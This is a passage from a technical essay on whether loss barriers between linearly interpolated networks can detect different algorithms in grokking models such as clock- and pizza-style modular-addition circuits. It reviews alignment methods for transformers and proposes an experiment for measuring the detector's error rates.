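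Rescaling a ReLU neuron can change its outgoing weights without affecting what the network computes, so these weights alone are not conclusive evidence of a changed circuit. The researchers also removed neurons one at a time and applied the same formula to the resulting changes in the scores. By this measure, the effective number of neurons rose from about 102 to 184 after the switch to the equalized rule. The computation therefore spread over more neurons, though less evenly than the outgoing weights suggest.

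This path is also curved, because it follows ordinary training. Both ends lie in the same loss landscape, since the switch changes neither the architecture nor the loss function. The evidence that the loss stayed low is weaker than in the path search, because it is based on test accuracy, which can barely change even when the loss changes a lot, as happens on the line between two exact clock-like networks.

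The circuits at the ends of the path are better understood than those in the path search. Networks trained from scratch under either rule passed the same checks for a Fourier-based algorithm and showed no sign of the pizza algorithm's extra factor. But with only the six strongest of the 15 possible frequencies for p = 31 left in the input weights, accuracy was 86% under the standard rule and 69% under the equalized one, so networks trained under the equalized rule depend on more frequencies.

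The effective number of neurons does not fully describe an endpoint either, because a network's history also affects the solution. Networks that switched to the equalized rule and networks that used it from the start both ended with about 254 effective neurons, but the first group reached 99.7% test accuracy and the second reached 97.5%.

During grokking under the standard rule, the effective number of neurons fell from about 255, when the networks first fitted their training questions, to between 151 and 172 by the time test accuracy reached 95%. It changed little afterward. The computation therefore became concentrated in fewer neurons as these networks moved from memorization to the general algorithm. The later switch spread it out again without a return to memorization, which shows that the number of neurons in use and the algorithm can change separately.

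The most useful test of the connectivity claim would measure loss along the straight line between a network's weights before and after the switch. A barrier there would separate two versions of the same algorithm. But the networks share their first 20,000 epochs of training, so a low barrier is likely for reasons unrelated to mechanism.

### Straight lines between branches of one training run

Lin and Wang (2026) made the closest published measurements to the missing comparison in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*. They trained 16 networks on addition mod 67 and saved copies of each at many points after it had memorized its training questions but before it began to generalize. They trained each copy for 500 epochs with the weight decay raised or lowered by 0.05 to 0.25 from its usual value of 2, then restored that value and continued training. They ran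 ten versions of each copy, for a total of 68,320 branches.

They compared each branch with the original run, taking each network when it first answered 95% of the test questions correctly. They measured the test loss at 51 points on the straight line between the two networks and used the same barrier formula as Entezari and colleagues. They did not align the neurons, since both networks came from the same partly trained one.

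The barrier fell toward zero as the change in weight decay came later in training. Late changes still affected when networks generalized, which happened earlier with more weight decay and later with less. Lin and Wang infer that early disturbances can send a network to a different solution, while later ones mostly affect how soon it reaches a solution. In the addition networks, this pattern was very consistent across all 16 seeds, with none excluded.

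The timing of circuit formation could explain this result. Nanda and colleagues found that a circuit develops for thousands of epochs before test accuracy rises. Once a network has settled on its frequencies and the phases of its neurons, later branches would inherit them, and their neurons would match without reordering. Earlier branches might still settle on different frequencies, which can produce a barrier between exact solutions. Lin and Wang did not classify the circuits, but reading the frequencies from their saved networks would test this explanation.

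The early barriers cannot come from a difference between clock and pizza circuits, because this network cannot form a clock circuit. It applies the same weights to a and b and adds the results before the ReLU, so each neuron's two phases are equal and the circuit is pizza-like.

Those barriers may be the best available evidence from trained addition networks that a barrier can appear without a change of algorithm, but this evidence is not decisive. Branches that split early may have the same features on different neurons, in which case aligning the neurons would remove the barrier. Networks that have just reached 95% accuracy may also still rely partly on memorized answers, which could differ between branches even if their general circuits are the same.

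A second experiment shows that the choice of loss also matters, because the same two networks can be linearly connected when measured by test loss but not by training loss. Lin and Wang trained another architecture on addition mod 97 and replaced weight decay with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The barrier in test loss was close to zero for almost all branches, but the barrier in training loss fell to zero only for late ones. This may be because blending two networks damages the answers they have memorized but leaves their general circuits intact.

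All of these measurements compare branches of a single run. They leave out the two cases that matter most for the claim about mechanisms: independent networks with the same algorithm but different frequencies, and networks with different algorithms. There seem to be no published barrier measurements for networks that learn group composition, even between branches of one run.

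## How known circuits could test connectivity as a mechanism detector

The design below is a proposal, not a published experiment. It treats the loss barrier as a detector for different mechanisms and uses networks with known circuits to measure how often the detector is wrong. "Mechanism" here means algorithm, because under the behavioral definition all networks that master the full table of questions would count as having the same mechanism. Measuring the barrier takes little compute, because the table is small. It is harder to find pairs of networks that differ in one respect at a time and to rule out poor alignment as the cause of a barrier.

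### Pairs that differ in one respect

The two networks in a pair must share an architecture. A one-layer transformer with ordinary attention is suitable for addition. Since the clock and pizza labels are disputed, researchers should choose networks from the two ends of the measured range of phase differences and product terms.

The easiest pair of networks to make shares an algorithm but uses different frequencies. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues multiply all input numbers by a constant to compare neurons of different frequencies, and the same trick can produce a whole network. For a multiplier d, the new network gives each number a the embedding that belonged to da, and each candidate answer c the output weights that belonged to dc. It treats a + b exactly as the old network treated da + db, so its loss on the full table is the same, but every frequency k has become dk. With p = 113 and d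 = 2, the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 become 28, 43, 31, 29 and 9, so the two networks have the same algorithm by construction but no frequencies in common. Training is also as likely to produce the relabeled network as the original, because random starting weights and a random training set don't favor any number.

Independent runs with the same frequencies are rarer. For p = 59 there are 29 frequencies and 118,755 ways to choose five of them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks per architecture. If each network chose five frequencies at random, about two pairs would have identical sets. Allowing one network in each pair to be relabeled would raise the number of matching pairs to about 60, because each set has 29 relabeled versions. The neurons' phases would still differ between the runs, so these pairs would be a fair test of alignment.

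The same search can match a clock-like network with a pizza-like one. If too few networks are strongly clock-like or pizza-like, researchers can fix the same embedding waves in both networks and train only the remaining weights. Relabeling the pizza-like network then gives a pair that differs in both algorithm and frequencies, which completes a two-by-two comparison.

For groups, the S₅ transformers of Chughtai and colleagues include one pair of networks that use the same representations and another pair in which one network uses the standard representation and the other uses sign-standard. However, these labels lack the kind of proofs available for networks without attention.

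Hand-built networks serve as controls. In Gromov's architecture, a lookup table and an ideal clock give essentially the same scores, so a barrier between them could not come from a difference in behavior. Very small networks also allow an exhaustive search over equivalent arrangements of their neurons. For p = 5, Tian's mixture of four- and six-neuron groups has 10 neurons, which can be ordered in 3.6 million ways. Reversing the signs of all of a squaring neuron's incoming weights leaves its output unchanged, which brings the total to 3.7 billion arrangements.

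### Removing a transformer's symmetries

Reordering neurons is not enough to align transformers. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, describe the other changes that leave a transformer's function intact. They fall into three groups:

- **The residual stream.** This is the list of coordinates that every layer reads from and adds to. One can rotate or reflect it with an orthogonal matrix, provided that every layer's weights compensate. The usual normalization layers, once rewritten in a standard form, depend only on the length of the list, which an orthogonal matrix preserves. In a transformer without normalization layers, any invertible matrix works.
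- **The attention heads.** Their order is arbitrary. Within a head, only the product of the query and key weights matters, and only the product of the value and output weights. One can therefore multiply the queries by an invertible matrix and undo this in the keys.
- **The neurons.** One can reorder them and, with ReLU, also split a neuron into two weaker copies.

Weight matching can also search over these changes. Theus and colleagues add learned matching, which starts from the weight-matching solution and improves it by gradient descent. At each step, they blend network A with the transformed network B, measure the blended network's ordinary loss, and adjust the transformation. The table gives the barriers they found between independently trained networks.

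| Alignment | Image classifiers, CIFAR-10 | Small GPT-2 language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, with only permutations of the residual stream | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with orthogonal matrices | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Considering only permutations would have led to the wrong conclusion that a barrier separates the image classifiers. The same mistake could happen with addition transformers, so a test must include the wider symmetries. None of these symmetries can change a network's frequencies. For example, rotating the residual stream changes the coordinates in which the embedding stores its waves, but not which waves it stores.

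Learned matching has two drawbacks for this test. First, it could overfit the questions on which researchers optimize it, because an orthogonal matrix for a residual stream of 128 coordinates has 8,128 free parameters, more than twice the number of questions in the table for p = 59. Researchers should therefore measure the barrier on other questions. Second, the barrier could fall even if the two circuits don't match. Five frequencies occupy only about 10 of the 128 coordinates, so a rotation could stop the circuits from interfering by moving B's waves into coordinates that A doesn't use.

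Theus and colleagues also tried "soft" permutations, which let one neuron correspond to a mixture of several. These improved the halfway network but generally changed the function of the transformed network. A test of the conjecture should exclude them because one end of the line would no longer be the network under study.

### When a failed search looks like a barrier

The measured barrier is only an upper limit, because a better search might find a lower one. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) report that the barrier between two Pythia language models with 160 million parameters was 6.04 after weight matching and 0.39 after the learned matching of Theus and colleagues. An improved version of learned matching lowered it to 0.27, and transforming both models instead of one lowered it to 0.18. Li and Shen prove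 that transforming both models adds no new symmetries, so the last improvement came entirely from a better search.

The starting point for learned matching also matters. When Theus and colleagues began without weight matching, a barrier remained after 15 passes through the data. When they used weight matching first, the barrier disappeared within one or two passes.

Barriers measured without alignment are almost meaningless. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compared all 1,225 pairs among 50 networks that solved a number-theory task with about 99% accuracy. Without alignment, every pair had a barrier, and the lowest accuracy on the line between the two networks' weights ranged from 11% to 82%. The paper attributes the barriers to the architecture's symmetries.

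Recovering the neuron order of a shuffled copy of a network is too easy a test for a search method. In *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi, 2026), weight matching recovered every neuron in such copies but did much worse on independently trained networks that each store a 3D scene. Halfway between two of these networks, image quality was 11.1 decibels with weight matching, 14.4 with the paper's own method and 16.2 with activation matching, where higher is better.

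A harder check would shuffle and rotate a closely related network instead of a copy. Two branches that separate late in training usually have almost no barrier between them, as Lin and Wang found for addition. After shuffling and rotating one branch, we would know that a good alignment exists, even though the branches had different weights to begin with. Sharma and colleagues faced a similar situation after removing most of the weights from their networks. Weight matching failed on these networks, although the permutation that aligned the complete networks also worked for them, so they don't treat a failed search as evidence for or against connectivity.

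Researchers can also use a known circuit to check the search for a neuron pairing. In an addition network, they can sort the neurons by frequency and phase and pair them by hand. If this gives a lower barrier than the search does, the search has failed to find the best pairing. A pizza network rewritten for ordinary attention has many equivalent versions, so researchers should try several and report the lowest barrier.

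### What to record along the line

*Flat oceans* (2026) measured how far blended networks' outputs were from those of the two originals, and found that the function can vary appreciably even when loss is low. For each blended network, a test should therefore record the loss, the accuracy, the average and smallest margins, and how far its output scores are from those of each original.

The points must also be close together. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) notes as a limitation that its measurements at 21 points could miss a rise in loss narrower than the gaps between them. A much finer grid takes little compute for a table of 3,481 questions, and one can add more points around the highest loss.

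Loss doesn't always rise steadily toward the middle of the path between two networks. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) found that some networks along the path had lower loss than the two at the ends, and measured the barrier from these low points where appropriate. Suppose the loss is 0.10 at both ends, dips to 0.07 near each end, and returns to 0.10 in the middle. Both barriers are worth reporting, because the usual formula gives 0 and measuring from the dips gives 0.03.

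How accuracy changes near the ends of the line between two networks may also show whether alignment worked. Kiss and colleagues found that accuracy often rises slightly a short way from one network, then falls toward the middle. For aligned ResNet-20 classifiers at 16 times the standard width, accuracy rose by an average of 0.18 percentage points a tenth of the way along. Without alignment, it fell by 0.07 points at the same place, and moving in a random direction gave no gain. At standard and double width, where barriers remained large after alignment, the gains were negligible.

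Addition networks that are always right cannot show a peak in accuracy, but their margins can provide similar information. For two unaligned clock-like networks of Gromov's kind, the margin should fall to 73% of its original value a tenth of the way along the line between them, and to 25% at the midpoint. Well-aligned networks with the same frequencies should keep nearly all of their margin.

The scores also need rescaling, because smaller scores can raise the loss without changing any answer. Ito and colleagues chose the scaling factor that minimized the loss on a fifth of the test set, then measured the loss on the rest. This method fails when a network answers every question correctly, because larger scores always lower its loss. The best factor is then infinite, and the barrier vanishes by definition. A better rule for addition is to rescale each blended network's scores so that their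 standard deviation equals the average of the two originals' standard deviations, weighted by their shares of the blend. A barrier that remains after this rescaling reflects damage to the pattern of the scores.

Researchers should also measure the circuits along the line, not only at its ends. They can record which frequencies are present, how far the neurons' phases differ, and the two older measures, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. If the middle network loses accuracy when they delete A's frequencies and also when they delete B's, it depends on both circuits.

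### Predictions and error rates

A barrier that remains after alignment and rescaling has at least four possible explanations. The networks may use different algorithms, as the mechanism claim requires. They may use different features (frequencies or representations). The alignment may have missed a symmetry, since the permutation conjecture, extended to all symmetries, predicts no such barrier between wide trained networks. Or the two circuits may interfere because the network is too narrow, which would not happen in a wide one. The table gives each explanation's prediction.

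| Pair | Different algorithms | Different features | Symmetry only | Lack of room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network and disguised copy | None | None | None | None |
| Same algorithm, same frequencies | None | None | None | None |
| Same algorithm, different frequencies | None | Barrier | None | Shrinks with width |
| Clock and pizza, same frequencies | Barrier | None | None | Shrinks with width |
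| Clock and pizza, different frequencies | Barrier | Barrier | None | Shrinks with width |
| S₅, same representations | None | None | None | None |
| S₅, standard and sign-standard | None | Barrier | None | Shrinks with width |
| Hand-built clock and lookup table | Barrier | Barrier | No prediction | Shrinks with width |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative because the first two explanations predict opposite results there. If clock and pizza are one algorithm, the first column should read "None" in both clock-and-pizza rows, and the lookup table is the only remaining case of different algorithms.

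These results give the detector's error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of same-algorithm pairs that have a barrier, and the false-negative rate is the share of different-algorithm pairs that don't. The threshold for counting something as a barrier should be set using the disguised relatives, for example at the level that 95% of them stay below.

Suppose, as an invented example, that we test 50 pairs of each kind. Among same-algorithm pairs, a barrier appears in 2 of those with the same frequencies and 40 of those with different frequencies. The overall false-positive rate is then 42%, but this average depends on the arbitrary choice to test equal numbers of both kinds. Ordinary training runs almost never share all their frequencies, so in practice the rate would be close to 80%. Among clock–pizza pairs, a barrier appears in 5 of those with the same frequencies and 40 of those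 with different frequencies, so the false-negative rates are 90% and 20%. Two ordinary runs would therefore be equally likely to have a barrier whether or not their algorithms differed, and finding one would provide no information about the algorithm. A single overall rate can hide this problem, which is visible when the rate for each kind of pair is reported separately.

Each network should appear in only one pair, or one unusual network could affect many results. Kiss and colleagues formed 50 separate pairs from 100 networks, which is a reasonable design to follow. Even if none of 50 pairs had a barrier, the true rate of barriers could still be about 6%.

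### Varying the width

Varying the width can show whether a low barrier comes from matching neurons or from spare capacity for both computations. If each neuron has a close counterpart in the other network, the barrier should be low even when the networks are fairly narrow. If spare capacity is the reason, the barrier should be high in narrow networks and fall as the width grows.

Training new networks at every width would confound the result, because width also affects whether networks learn clocks or pizzas. Training two narrow networks once and then padding both with idle neurons is cleaner, because it adds width without changing either circuit. The residual stream needs padding too. Theus and colleagues describe how to place a transformer in a wider one without changing its function, and they used this method to connect image classifiers with 256 and 512 residual coordinates.

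Suppose networks A and B use circuits with different frequencies, and there is a barrier between them at their original width. After padding, alignment can put B's circuit on neurons that are idle in A. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, the network halfway between A and B then outputs a scaled-down sum of their scores, so rescaling should remove the barrier if A and B have similar margins. If padding removes the barrier in this way, the barrier was due to too few spare neurons, even if the two algorithms differ.

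As a second test, once a pair has a low barrier, researchers can randomly reorder B's neurons and measure the barrier again. If it was low because neurons matched, it should rise. If each circuit uses only a tenth of a padded layer, a random order puts about a tenth of B's active neurons in the same positions as A's, so the barrier should stay mostly low.

Ito and colleagues also measured interference directly. They fed B's internal signals into A's next layer of weights and divided the size of the response by the size of A's response to its own signals. This ratio fell as the networks became wider. In addition networks, a small ratio together with a low barrier would suggest spare capacity, while a ratio near 1 would be consistent with matching neurons. Weight decay should stay the same throughout, because it also affects interference.

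### From addition to image and language models

One counterexample, even in a very simple network, would refute the claim that a barrier no symmetry removes always marks a difference in algorithm. The relabeled pair is a promising candidate because its shared algorithm doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. But the barrier must remain after rescaling and when the networks have extra capacity, and researchers must show that no symmetry removes it. Failing to find such a symmetry, even after a long search, wouldn't prove that none exists. For exact solutions, calculation or an exhaustive search can settle the question, but the result would then need to hold for trained networks too.

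A defender could limit the claim to natural data, where frequencies have no obvious counterpart. Tian and colleagues list several reasons why results on modular arithmetic may not carry over. Modular arithmetic data contain no noise, while noise in real data could make low-loss regions less clean. Their account of what the network must learn relies on symmetries such as a + b = b + a, which may have no equivalent in general datasets. They also trained on half of the table, an uncommon split in practice. These are good reasons to doubt that the error rates would be the same for image classifiers, but they don't support the universal claim, and a claim limited to natural data would need its own evidence.

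Success on addition would establish much less than failure. If the barrier separated clocks from pizzas perfectly and was unaffected by differences in frequency, that might be because addition networks contain a few clean circuits that occupy most of their active neurons. A language model performs many computations at once, so a barrier could come from any of them, and a difference in one small circuit might barely affect the total loss.

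Barriers between large models are hard to interpret without known circuits. Li and Shen found that the barrier stayed low between two Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters but was significantly higher between two OLMo models with 7 billion. They suggest that training data, initialization and optimization contribute to the difference. Nobody knows whether the OLMo models differ more in mechanism than the Pythia models do. The zero barriers that Theus and colleagues found between image classifiers are equally ambiguous. The classifiers may share a mechanism, or learned matching may connect networks with different mechanisms just as well.

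Training networks to differ in a known way could narrow this gap. Researchers could independently train many image classifiers like those of Lubana and colleagues, some to rely on a small box in the image and others on the photograph itself. They could then align the networks using the full set of symmetries and compare the barriers within each group to those between groups. This would measure the connectivity test's error rates on image classifiers for one known difference, although that difference is in what information the networks use rather than how they compute with it.
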